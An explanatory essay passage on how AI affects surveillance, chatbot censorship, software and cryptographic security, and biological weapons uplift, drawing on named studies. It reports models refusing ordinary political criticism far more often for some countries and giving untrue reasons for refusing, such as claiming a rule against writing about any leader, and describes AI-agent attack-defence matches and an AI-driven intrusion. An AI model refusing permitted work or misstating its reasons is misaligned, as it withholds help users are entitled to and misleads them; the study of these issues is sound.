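Chatbots might matter to surveillance mainly because they help people build surveillance systems that they could not have built before. In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts, which it traced to China, that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for finding human rights demonstrations on social media, according to *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026). For that audit, Hussain and a colleague put surveillance requests to ChatGPT's public website between March and May 2026. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 requests they made in plain language, without any trick to get round its safeguards.

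The researchers refined their prompts by trying them on ChatGPT, and they wanted to see what kinds of help it would give, so their results don't show that it helps with 60% of surveillance requests in general. Some of the requests could also have come from an engineer with an ordinary technical job. The count also doesn't measure how much ChatGPT adds to what a user could already do, which probably depends on the user. A national security service already employs people who can write such software, so a chatbot may add more to what a small police force or a jealous husband can do.

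### False alarms and missed threats

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, accept that AI helps autocrats in some settings but argue that it can't give them the control many people fear. A prediction system gives each person a score, and somebody has to decide how high a score counts as risky. Lowering that threshold catches more of the regime's opponents but also more innocent people, who resent it, and raising it lets more opponents through. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma" and say that better AI can't remove it.

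In their main example, a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats to the regime, and is 99% accurate. If that means it flags 99% of the threats and clears 99% of everyone else, it will flag about ten real threats, along with

999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

innocent people. Only about one in a thousand of those it flags is a threat. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because a system that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.999% of the population.

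Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. However, the 1% figure used in the calculation might change.

| False-positive rate | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people per real threat found |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 10,000 | about 1,000 |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | about 100 |
| 0.01% | about 100 | about 10 |
| 0.001% | about 10 | about 1 |

At 0.01%, innocent people still outnumber threats by ten to one, so Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that the trade-off remains. But calling it the same dilemma ignores a roughly hundredfold drop in the number of people to investigate. A police force that could not investigate 10,000 people might easily investigate 110.

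Whether a system can reach 0.01% depends on its task. Police who match a face against a photograph can check whether the match was right and improve the system. Predicting who will become a dissident is much harder, because there are few examples to learn from, and when the police detain an innocent person as a precaution, they never find out what that person would have done. Anastasopoulos and Lian similarly grant that AI works well for confirming the identity of someone the state already suspects, but not for picking suspects out of the whole population. They and Beraja's team can both be right, because facial recognition is mostly used to confirm identities.

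The false-positive rate also applies each time the system runs. If it scanned the same million people every day, at that 0.01% rate it would raise about 36,500 false alarms a year. Those alarms might fall on thousands of different people or on the same hundred people each day, depending on what causes the errors.

A second check can make up for a poor first one. If the regime runs another test on the 10,010 people whom the first system flagged, and this test also flags 99% of the threats and clears 99% of the innocent, about 100 innocent people remain flagged. That is as many as if the first system had wrongly flagged a hundredth as many people, and the regime still has nearly all its targets. Doctors do something similar when they follow a cheap screening test with a more careful one.

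Anastasopoulos and Lian reply that human checks create a bottleneck. At ten minutes a case, 10,010 cases would take about 1,670 hours, which is most of a year's work for one official. That is manageable for a single scan, but daily scans would require more than 200 people to do the checks for every million residents. A language model could read the files much more cheaply, so this is one way better AI could help. But the second check is useful only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If both systems learned from the same police records, a person wrongly flagged by one will probably be flagged by the other.

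Two of their other reasons for doubt are stronger. People adapt once they know what a system looks for, by wearing masks, leaving their phones at home or inventing new slang. Officials also distort the data, hiding incidents when their superiors want calm and exaggerating threats when they want vigilance. A more capable model may learn new slang quickly, but it will struggle to recover an incident that nobody recorded.

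### Regimes that accept false alarms

The dilemma exists only if a regime loses something by punishing innocent people. Blix and Glimmer's point about American visas applies here too, since errors can be useful to a government that wants to frighten people. According to research that Hussain cites, the authorities in Xinjiang have sometimes acted on the platform's uncertain results.

Governments differ in how many innocent people they are willing to punish for each opponent they catch. A government willing to punish 5,000 would act on every alert from the 99% accurate system, which flags about 1,000 innocent people per opponent. A government willing to punish only 50 would not use that system, but it would use one with a false-positive rate of 0.01%, which flags about ten. More accurate AI would therefore spare many innocent people under the first government, but it would also give the second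 a reason to start using such a system.

The calculation also counts every correct alert as a success, which is true only from the regime's point of view. A "threat" may be a woman who organises a peaceful march. In 2019 the Moscow metro's surveillance system correctly identified Nikolay Glukhin after he demonstrated alone. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the use of facial recognition had violated his right to privacy.

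Anastasopoulos and Lian's main evidence that false alarms reduce support for a regime comes from China's pandemic controls. A green, yellow or red "health code" on each person's phone determined whether they could travel or enter public places. Some people got a red code and were quarantined without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. Protests broke out across the country in November 2022, and on 7 December the government abruptly dropped many of its restrictions.

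That is weak evidence about false alarms, because the lockdowns also confined people whose codes were correct. Nor is it a false alarm that officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red, since they did it deliberately to stop them travelling to a protest. The episode shows how easily a system for controlling disease can be used to control protest, even if it makes no errors.

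### Who carries out the orders

A regime also needs people to act on what its software finds. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) argues that autocrats still depend for enforcement on police and soldiers who can shirk, defect or disobey.

Iran gives this argument some support. After the protests that began in 2022, the government installed AI cameras to detect women who broke the dress code, but many women went on breaking it. In January 2026 millions of people protested in all 31 provinces despite the cameras, and the regime found enough men who were willing to shoot them. Anastasopoulos and Lian attribute the regime's survival to live ammunition, foreign militias and a death toll that may have passed 30,000.

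AI may also reduce the number of people whose loyalty a ruler needs. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought facial recognition, and that more of those they did hire worked at desks. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Democracy Dies in Data Centers* warns that AI could automate violence as well as surveillance. If armed drones chose and attacked their own targets, no soldier could refuse to fire, though a regime would still depend on the crews who maintain and launch the drones. So Lian's limit is real for now, but it could weaken as machines do more of the work.

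### How repression spoils the censor's data

Censors also have to find a few forbidden messages among many harmless ones. In September 2025 a live microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) describes a user of WeChat, the Chinese messaging app, who joked about this to a colleague. The message vanished from his phone, and the colleague never received it.

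Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, explains that China's platforms turned to AI because human reviewers could not keep up with more than a billion internet users. Software now screens content first, and people judge the doubtful cases. It is unclear whether this has saved the state much money. One Taiwanese estimate put China's spending on domestic security in 2019 at 1,332 billion yuan, more than its official military budget.

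People still make the final judgements partly because repression spoils the data from which the software learns. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) recounts how the political scientist Eddie Yang tested this with 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network. Yang had obtained a model that a Chinese social media company used to score how politically sensitive a post was. Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* reports that AI becomes less accurate at censorship as repression increases, especially during political crises. Citizens who fear punishment keep quiet or use coded language, so the data contain few examples of what they would say if they stopped being afraid. They are most likely to stop being afraid during a crisis, which is also when the regime most needs the censorship to work.

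Adding uncensored posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter improved the model significantly, while adding more posts from censored platforms hardly helped. Law is more skeptical of this remedy, because people inside China use slang and wordplay that seldom appear on foreign platforms. He cites academic simulations in which imported data did not make up for the bias. Farrell also accepts that the remedy has limits, so they disagree mostly about how much it helps.

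In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang and Roberts (2023) point out that free speech in democracies gives censors elsewhere useful training data. As a defence, Law suggests that Chinese people who post on Western platforms should write plainly, so that censors can't learn the coded language people use in China.

Yang argues in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that better algorithms, more computing power and more data won't solve the problem. This may underestimate the technology, and therefore the danger to its victims. A language model trained on a large part of the internet has already learned from much uncensored Chinese text, so a censor who uses one gets some of the benefit that Yang found in the Twitter data. Such models also need fewer examples. Hussain cites research showing that GPT-3, released in 2020, could already sort text accurately enough for many practical tasks after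 seeing only a few.

Law writes that AI can't censor ideas it has never read. The protesters of November 2022 understood this when they held up blank sheets of paper, which contained no forbidden words. But an official who works out what a blank sheet means can explain it to a language model in one sentence, whereas an older system might have needed thousands of labelled pictures. Censors will probably still fail to anticipate new forms of protest but adapt to them faster.

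### Alignment methods as a censor's tools

A government can also control what a chatbot tells people. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argue that alignment methods, the techniques that make a model behave as its developer intends, are themselves dual-use. These methods can make a model refuse to explain how to build a bomb, for example, but they describe three stages at which the same methods can suppress political facts.

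The first method is to filter the data before training. Developers remove pornography, personal details and other unwanted text, using either lists of words and websites or a second model that recognises such text. The same filter can remove accounts of a massacre if it is given a different list. This is the most thorough method, because a model can't repeat a fact it never learned unless somebody supplies it later. It is also the most expensive, because changing the filter means retraining the model from scratch.

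The next step is preference training. Usually, people compare pairs of answers and choose the better one, and a separate "reward model" learns to predict their choices. Further training then makes the chatbot more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure works the same way for any subject. If the people comparing answers prefer refusals to questions about nerve gas or Tiananmen Square, the chatbot learns to refuse those questions. Some developers use written principles instead of human comparisons, which makes the aims even easier to change. Preference training costs less than filtering but is less thorough, because the model still has the knowledge and further training can undo the refusals.

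Run-time rules are the easiest and most superficial way to control what a model says. A developer can give the model hidden instructions before each conversation, or have a separate program check its answers and block some of them. Financial Times journalists watched a Chinese model, Yi-large, produce an answer critical of Xi and then replace it with a refusal. Private owners can use such rules too. Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked from his company's chatbot, Grok, and its tone soon changed, apparently because of new hidden instructions. Some of the changes also led Grok to praise Hitler, which shows that the effects of these rules are hard to control.

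China provides the clearest evidence that governments use all three. Rules from August 2023 require chatbots to reflect "socialist core values" and forbid content that threatens national unity or the government's authority. According to reports that Ball and Hackemann cite, Chinese companies filter out problematic text before training. The reports also say that the regulator requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions that test whether a model's answers are safe, and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model must refuse. About half of the questions it must refuse concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

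Societies disagree about where free speech ends, and not every refusal is worrying censorship. Ball and Hackemann therefore count a use as misuse only if it violates internationally recognised human rights or serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor challenge it. Who should set a model's rules is a separate question that belongs under attempts to favour good uses.

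Governments can censor chatbots without alignment methods by banning them altogether, and Western chatbots are already unavailable in China. But a country that bans chatbots also loses their help with programming, medicine and business. Alignment methods reduce this loss because they let a government have a useful chatbot that doesn't discuss politics.

Progress in making refusals reliable also helps censors. A technique that prevents people from tricking a model into explaining how to make a bomb should also prevent them from tricking it into describing what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989. Ball and Hackemann mention a libertarian view that such tricks are a safeguard for freedom, like the software people use to get around internet blocks. They do not share the conclusion that alignment research should stop, but its success does have this drawback.

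### Ten models and the criticism of governments

Refusals can follow the same pattern in countries whose governments don't demand it. The Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on what Meta's social networks may remove, tested ten models from six companies in March 2026. Its report, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), covers five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or seldom enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). The researchers asked each model for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about a leader, an office, a ruling institution and the government in general. They made each request five times, in English, from Australia.

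On average, the models refused 14% of these requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones, but there were large differences between models.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
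| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The American models Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3 Pro have about the same gap as the two Chinese DeepSeek models, so a gap of this size evidently doesn't require a censorship law in the developer's own country. These gaps are averages over five places, though, and don't show how the models compare on China alone.

The models often gave untrue reasons for refusing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi, sometimes saying that it did not write such material about any political leader. But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. A user who asked only about Xi could not have known that the model had no such rule.

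The Board could not determine the cause. One possible cause is training data. Ball and Hackemann cite research in which Western models self-censored when prompted in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, but the Board wrote in English, so this explanation fits its results less well. Another possible cause is caution about users' safety. Models refused flyers more often than limericks, and several responses included a warning that a flyer could put people in danger, which is true in Saudi Arabia but hardly applies to someone in Australia. Taiwan complicates any explanation based on local law, because it protects free speech well but had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten, perhaps because the models treated its dispute with China as a sensitive subject.

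The Board also asked the models for opinions, which they declined to give 41% of the time for both groups of places. When they answered, they were more likely to say that people should not protest against the restrictive governments, often because protest there is dangerous or illegal. This advice may protect the person who receives it, but it may also help the government that made protest dangerous.

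The test was limited to seven standard requests, ten places that the Board picked deliberately, and models that already have successors. It also ran without some of the extra filters that customers might encounter, so it measured the underlying models rather than the chatbots most people use.

Ball and Hackemann argue against abandoning alignment because the methods that could enable censorship also prevent serious harm. A developer who gave up preference training to avoid censorship would also lose the model's refusals to help with nerve gas. They cite cases of people who killed themselves after conversations with poorly safeguarded chatbots, and argue that criminals and terrorists would find unaligned models much more useful. The need for reliable control also grows as AI systems do more without supervision.

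But the same methods can be used to refuse different things. The Board also asked the models to justify violence against leaders or to write limericks endorsing it, and together they refused about 93% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast never refused to write ordinary political criticism, such as a flyer against the King of Thailand. Yet even if the other eight models refused every violent request, these two must have refused roughly 60% or more of theirs for the average to be that high.

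## Attack and defence in software and biology

Refusals work best when harmful requests look different from harmless ones. In software security they often look the same, because engineers and criminals may both ask a model to find a program's flaws. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) points out that refusing all such requests also denies help to defenders. If a model answers them, the outcome depends on whether attackers or defenders can do more with the answers.

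The offence-defence balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending in a given field. The idea comes from military studies. In one common version, if a country must spend $3 million on its forces to defeat a neighbour that has spent $1 million on defence, the balance is 3 to 1. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* by Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) objects that this version treats the ratio as fixed, however much the two sides spend.

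Other writers use the term to mean the damage attacks do, or how tempting it is to attack. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) doubts that an overall verdict for cybersecurity is very useful, since the goal is to help defenders whichever side is ahead. Some people also doubt that technology changes the balance much, because rates of death in conflict show no clear long-run trend. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies that these rates don't measure the balance, because they also depend on how often people choose to fight.

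The balance depends partly on who acts first, since a defender who finds a weakness before attackers do can quietly remove it. It also depends on how fast people can fix the weakness and whether the fix reaches everyone at risk. A company can fix its own website for every visitor in an afternoon, but the maker of a hospital pump may have to wait for thousands of hospitals to install an update.

The same considerations affect whether to publish a weakness. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) cites the legal scholar Peter Swire, who argued that openness about software code helps defenders more than hackers. Software flaws are hard to keep secret, and programmers who learn of one can change the code. By contrast, an army has little to gain from publishing a map of its minefields.

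### When both sides get better tools

AI may give attackers and defenders the same improvement at the same time. To see what would follow, Garfinkel and Dafoe model a contest to find "zero-days", flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. A program has *N* flaws, of which the attacker finds *A* and the defender finds *D*, each at random. The attacker can then expect to have

zero-days = *A* × (1 − *D*/*N*).

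Suppose there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10. The defender will probably have found only one of the attacker's 10, which leaves the attacker nine to use. If each side finds 50, the attacker has 25 left. If each finds 90, the attacker has nine, and if each finds all 100, none. Better tools therefore help attackers until each side can find half the flaws, and help defenders after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a wall along a border, which does little good until it covers nearly the whole border, because attackers go through the gaps.

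The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that defenders do better if both sides tend to find the same flaws, which seems likely if attackers and defenders use the same AI model.

It is less realistic to assume that a flaw stops mattering as soon as the defender finds it. If both sides find *x* flaws and defenders repair only a share *r* of those they find, the attacker still has *x*(1 − *rx*/*N*) usable flaws.

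| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Left for the attacker if defenders repair all they find | Left if defenders repair 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.6 |
| 25 | 18.8 | 22.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 40 |
| 75 | 18.8 | 52.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 60 |

When defenders repair half or less of the flaws they find, better tools keep helping attackers until there are no flaws left to find. So we can't tell which side AI favours from how well it finds flaws unless we also know how many of them defenders repair.

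### Finding and repairing flaws in DARPA's contest

The largest test of AI's ability to find and repair software flaws was the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems spent about 143 hours, without human help, searching real open-source software for flaws that the organisers had planted and trying to repair them.

Together the seven systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43. Cybersecurity Dive reported these results as 77% and 61%, based on DARPA's initial total of 70 planted flaws. DARPA later corrected the total to 63, which raises the figures to 86% and 68%, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The same page at one point describes the 68% as a share of the flaws the teams identified, but that share is 80% (43 of 54). Bengio and colleagues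 attribute the original 77% to a single system, but it was the combined result of all seven, and any one of them would have found fewer flaws.

Progress had been fast. In the semifinal a year earlier, the teams had found 37% of the planted flaws and repaired 25%.

The systems left eleven of the flaws they found unrepaired, partly because of ordinary breakdowns. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the contest, describes systems that stopped working partway through and one team whose software for submitting repairs had a bug. But repairing a flaw is also harder than demonstrating one, which takes only a single input that makes the program misbehave. A good repair has to prevent the misbehaviour for every such input without changing anything else the program does.

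Zhang and colleagues tested this with two simpler AI agents, giving each an input that triggered the flaw. Many repairs passed all the automatic tests, but human reviewers found that 20 of 53 from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other were wrong. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause. Others changed how the program worked in ways the tests didn't cover, or added a new bug.

These mistakes hurt defenders more than attackers. An attacker whose attempt fails can try something else, while a defender who installs a bad repair may stop worrying about a flaw that is still there. However, making a program crash is usually only the first step towards breaking into it, so not every unrepaired flaw would have given an attacker a way in.

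### AI agents against each other

In DARPA's contest, nobody attacked the software while the systems were repairing it. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches in which AI agents attacked and defended software at the same time. In each 15-minute match, two teams each received an identical computer with security flaws. One agent on each team defended its own computer while another attacked the opponent's. All the agents used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.

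The defending agents repaired at least one flaw in 54.3% of cases, while the attacking agents gained access in 28.3%, a statistically significant difference. But one repair doesn't make a machine safe, and a careless repair can stop it working. The defenders' success rate fell to 23.9% when success also required keeping their services running throughout, and to 15.2% when it required that nobody break in as well. Neither figure differed significantly from the attackers' 28.3%.

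Balassone and colleagues conclude that their results challenge claims that AI favours attackers. They are right that whether it does depends on what counts as a successful defence. But a test with only 46 results on each side could easily miss a real difference between rates of 15% and 28%. The defenders also began with full control of their machines, while the attackers knew only an address. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the agent software, and the model dates from 2025.

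The contest also gave every machine an attentive defender, which many real organisations lack. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that the eventual advantage for defenders that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe will arrive only if companies invest in defence. An attacker can use a new tool immediately on a small company that has no security staff. Bengio and colleagues add that defenders in critical industries need assurance that an AI tool is reliable before they adopt it, and that there are no standard ways to provide this assurance. Attackers can do without it, and they can also avoid having their requests monitored by running open-weight models on their own computers.

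Evidence from real attacks is inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues describe an intrusion, reported in November 2025, in which AI did 80 to 90% of the work and people stepped in only for important decisions. They found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI, but could not tell whether AI had made attacks more frequent or severe overall. An apparent increase may also mean that companies have become better at noticing attacks.

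As of February 2026, there were no known reports of AI carrying out a real cyberattack alone from start to finish. Three months later, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's multi-step attack simulations.

### What defenders did with Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave that model to selected defenders before releasing anything similar to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within about a month, roughly 50 partners had used it to find more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla was well placed to benefit because it pays people to repair its code and most copies of Firefox update themselves.

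Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws rated serious and found that 91% were real and 62% were serious. By 22 May Anthropic had told the projects' maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and the maintainers had repaired 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time.

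That was too early to judge, since software developers conventionally get 90 days to repair a flaw before its finder makes it public. The November figures are more worrying. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an analysis by the security company VulnCheck, counted 37,966 findings on Anthropic's public list, with only 217 marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes since September.

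The 0.6% figure understates the share of AI-found flaws that defenders repair. Many of the findings are unconfirmed, and some will turn out to be mistakes. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) also notes that the list omits flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products, so the real number of repairs is higher, though outsiders can't tell by how much.

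Repair goes faster when the people who find a flaw also own the code. Anthropic reports that in three weeks, businesses used another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to repair more than 2,100 flaws, mostly in their own software. Volunteers who receive a report from a stranger have to understand it, decide whether the flaw is real and find time to fix it. Anthropic has since said it will gradually shift its support from finding flaws to repairing them and getting the repairs installed.

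Installing a repair matters because publishing it can also help attackers. They can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't updated. AI speeds up that comparison too, so a repair that protects Firefox users within days may leave the owners of a neglected server worse off for a while.

### Attacks and proofs in cryptography

In cryptography, it matters a great deal who finds a weakness first. In July 2026, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* announced that Mythos Preview, working with one Anthropic researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital documents. HAWK was designed to resist quantum computers and was a candidate to become an American standard. Experts had examined it for two years. The attack took the model 60 hours, cost about $100,000 and effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, measured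 in bits. Each bit doubles an attacker's work, so halving the number of bits makes the keys far easier to break.

HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. Nobody had deployed it, so it didn't need replacing. If a criminal or a spy agency had made the same discovery after HAWK became a standard, they could have kept it secret and forged signatures.

On 30 November Anthropic published four more papers, with computer-checked proofs, based on the work of an unreleased Claude model. They concern lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Some lattice problems, such as finding the shortest route between two points of the grid, seem to be very hard even for quantum computers, and the new American encryption standards rely on that difficulty. One paper describes a faster quantum attack on certain lattice problems, and the other three support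 the security of some kinds of lattice system. A panel of cryptographers found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack does not break the two main standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, though it expects the attack to improve. The panel advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards.

Three supportive papers don't outweigh one attack just because there are more of them, since a single attack that worked on a standard would matter more than all three. But a security proof can last longer than an ordinary repair, because it rules out a whole class of attacks as long as its assumptions hold, even if attackers have a better model.

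When an encryption standard fails, replacing it takes years because it is built into browsers, bank cards and other equipment. Switching to a better method also doesn't protect messages already sent, because anyone who stored an encrypted copy can read it once they can break the old method.

### The cost of defending in a hurry

If attackers now need less time to exploit a flaw, defenders have reason to install patches sooner, with less testing. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the country. The Associated Press reported no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack caused them (*Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage.

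The National Security Agency's outage has the clearest link to patching. The director of national intelligence attributed it to the rush to repair flaws that AI had found. One official's explanation for one outage doesn't show that hurried repairs caused the others. But it illustrates a risk of patching that DARPA's count of repaired flaws leaves out, and why Balassone and colleagues counted a defence as successful only if the service stayed up.

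Another way for a firm to protect itself is to use less AI. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, describes a "deployment paradox" in which a more capable system leads a firm to do exactly that. In his model the firm chooses how widely to deploy AI, *α*, and how much to spend on security, *d*. Its profit is

(*θ* + *μ*)*α* − *α*²/2 − [*α*/(*α* + *d*)] × *λαθ* − *d*.

Here *θ* is the capability of the AI, *μ* is how ready the firm is to use it, and *λ* reflects how damaging a break-in would be. The first two terms are the benefit of AI minus the cost of reorganising work around it. The fraction in square brackets is the chance of a break-in, and *λαθ* is the damage from one. Damage rises with capability because Choi assumes that firms give more capable systems wider access to data and more freedom to act, without improving the controls on them. Someone who takes over such a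 system can do more harm.

If the firm chooses its security spending to maximise profit, and *λθ* is at least 1, its best level of deployment is

*α* = *θ* + *μ* + 1 − 2√(*λθ*),

as long as that is positive. This falls as capability rises until *θ* reaches *λ*. For example, let *λ* be 4 and *μ* be 6. At a capability of 1, the firm deploys 4 units of AI. At a capability of 4 it deploys only 3, and it returns to 4 units when capability reaches 9. Its profit follows the same path, falling from 8 to 4.5 before recovering, so at a capability of 4 the firm would do better to keep its old system if it could.

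The paradox disappears if the firm gives each system only the access its task requires, because greater capability then no longer makes a break-in more damaging. Choi cites a 2026 survey in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more privileges than they needed. That makes the assumption plausible but, as he acknowledges, doesn't show that more capable systems get more access than weaker ones. The model shows that the paradox is possible, but nobody has measured how many firms it affects.

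### How much AI helps novices in biology

In biology, the main worry is that AI will let untrained people make weapons that only experts could make before. Models have much of the knowledge needed. Bengio and colleagues cite a test in which OpenAI's 2025 model o3 beat 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology experiments. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons.

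To find out whether this knowledge provides uplift, researchers have to compare people who use AI with similar people who use only the internet. They can't ethically or legally ask either group to make a weapon, so they use harmless tasks that require similar skills. Early trials found little or no effect, but they were small and tested models that are now old. A later trial by Anthropic found that AI with its safeguards removed helped substantially with tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon.

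Two trials from 2026 suggest that the answer depends on whether people work at a screen or in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* gave novices eight sets of problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to AI models were about 4.2 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts on three of the four sets for which expert scores were available. The models often did even better on their own, so the novices evidently weren't getting the most out of them.

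*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted practical laboratory tasks that represented steps in producing a virus, using either AI and the internet or the internet alone. Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.7 to 2.6.

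So few people finished that the trial could have missed even a doubling of the success rate. It also used mid-2025 models, and newer ones may explain practical work better. Still, its results differ greatly from those of the screen-based trial. A novice can copy a model's answer to a written question, but in the laboratory he has to carry out the answer himself, notice when something looks wrong and describe it accurately.

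Neither trial measured how much AI helps people who already have laboratory skills. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about whether the greater danger comes from novices or from experts whom AI makes faster. Experts are better able to use specialised biological models, which also have fewer safeguards. Only 3% of the 375 such tools in one survey had any safeguards.

### Why a vaccine is not like a software update

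AI can help defenders in biology design vaccines and drugs and recognise new diseases. But design took up little of the time needed to get a Covid-19 vaccine to the public. Moderna, an American company, finalised the design of its vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised it in December. An AI system that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only two days out of about eleven months.

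Most of the remaining time went on testing and manufacturing. A trial has to wait for people's immune systems to respond and for enough volunteers to be exposed to the virus in ordinary life. A software company can test a repair on a copy of the program, and can often restore the old version if an update causes trouble. Doctors can't remove a vaccine once they've given it, so regulators have good reason to want evidence first.

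Vaccines are also slower to distribute than software repairs. Once a software repair exists, another copy costs almost nothing, and a device can install it overnight. Factories have to make every dose of a vaccine, lorries have to carry it, often refrigerated, and a nurse has to give it to someone who may refuse. In both cases, the poorest people are often the last to be protected, but an unvaccinated person can also pass the disease on.

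Better detection lets a response begin sooner, but someone still has to collect samples, and a disease may spread before anyone feels ill. Bengio and colleagues also describe efforts to stop attackers earlier by having companies that make DNA to order screen what customers request. This resembles Garfinkel and Dafoe's wall, since an attacker turned away by one company can look for another that doesn't screen.

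### How long a defender's lead lasts

A defender who gets a better model before attackers do has only limited time to use that lead. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, note that cheaper open-weight models have matched expensive ones, often within a year. They show mathematically that if a measure of performance has a maximum, cheap models eventually almost catch up with the best ones, but if it has no maximum, the best may stay ahead permanently.

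A model can find at most 100% of a program's flaws, so attackers with cheap models should eventually find nearly everything that defenders can find now, but this won't help them if the flaws have been fixed by then. A few months' head start may give defenders enough time to fix the flaws in a well-maintained browser. A hospital that hasn't updated its equipment in five years gains little from the head start and faces better-equipped attackers when it ends. Developers also have a lasting advantage with new code, because they can check it with the best available model before anyone outside sees it.

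Removing a weakness is much harder in biology than in software. Finding out how a virus infects people doesn't make anyone immune, and an attacker's model only needs to be good enough to help make one dangerous agent. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) warns that even a defender with a very capable model of proteins may not easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a somewhat weaker one.

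For now, the difficulty of laboratory work gives defenders some time. They could use part of it to prepare protection that works before anyone has identified the threat, such as cleaner indoor air and drugs that act against many viruses. Clean air in a school would protect children from both natural and deliberate outbreaks, but the filters have to be installed before an outbreak starts.

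## What has to happen before a more capable model does good

Many of the benefits people expect from AI depend on work that a better model doesn't do, just as pupils breathe cleaner air only if somebody buys and installs the filters. Optimists usually accept this and expect people to do the work, because people have generally done it for earlier technologies.

### The optimists' argument

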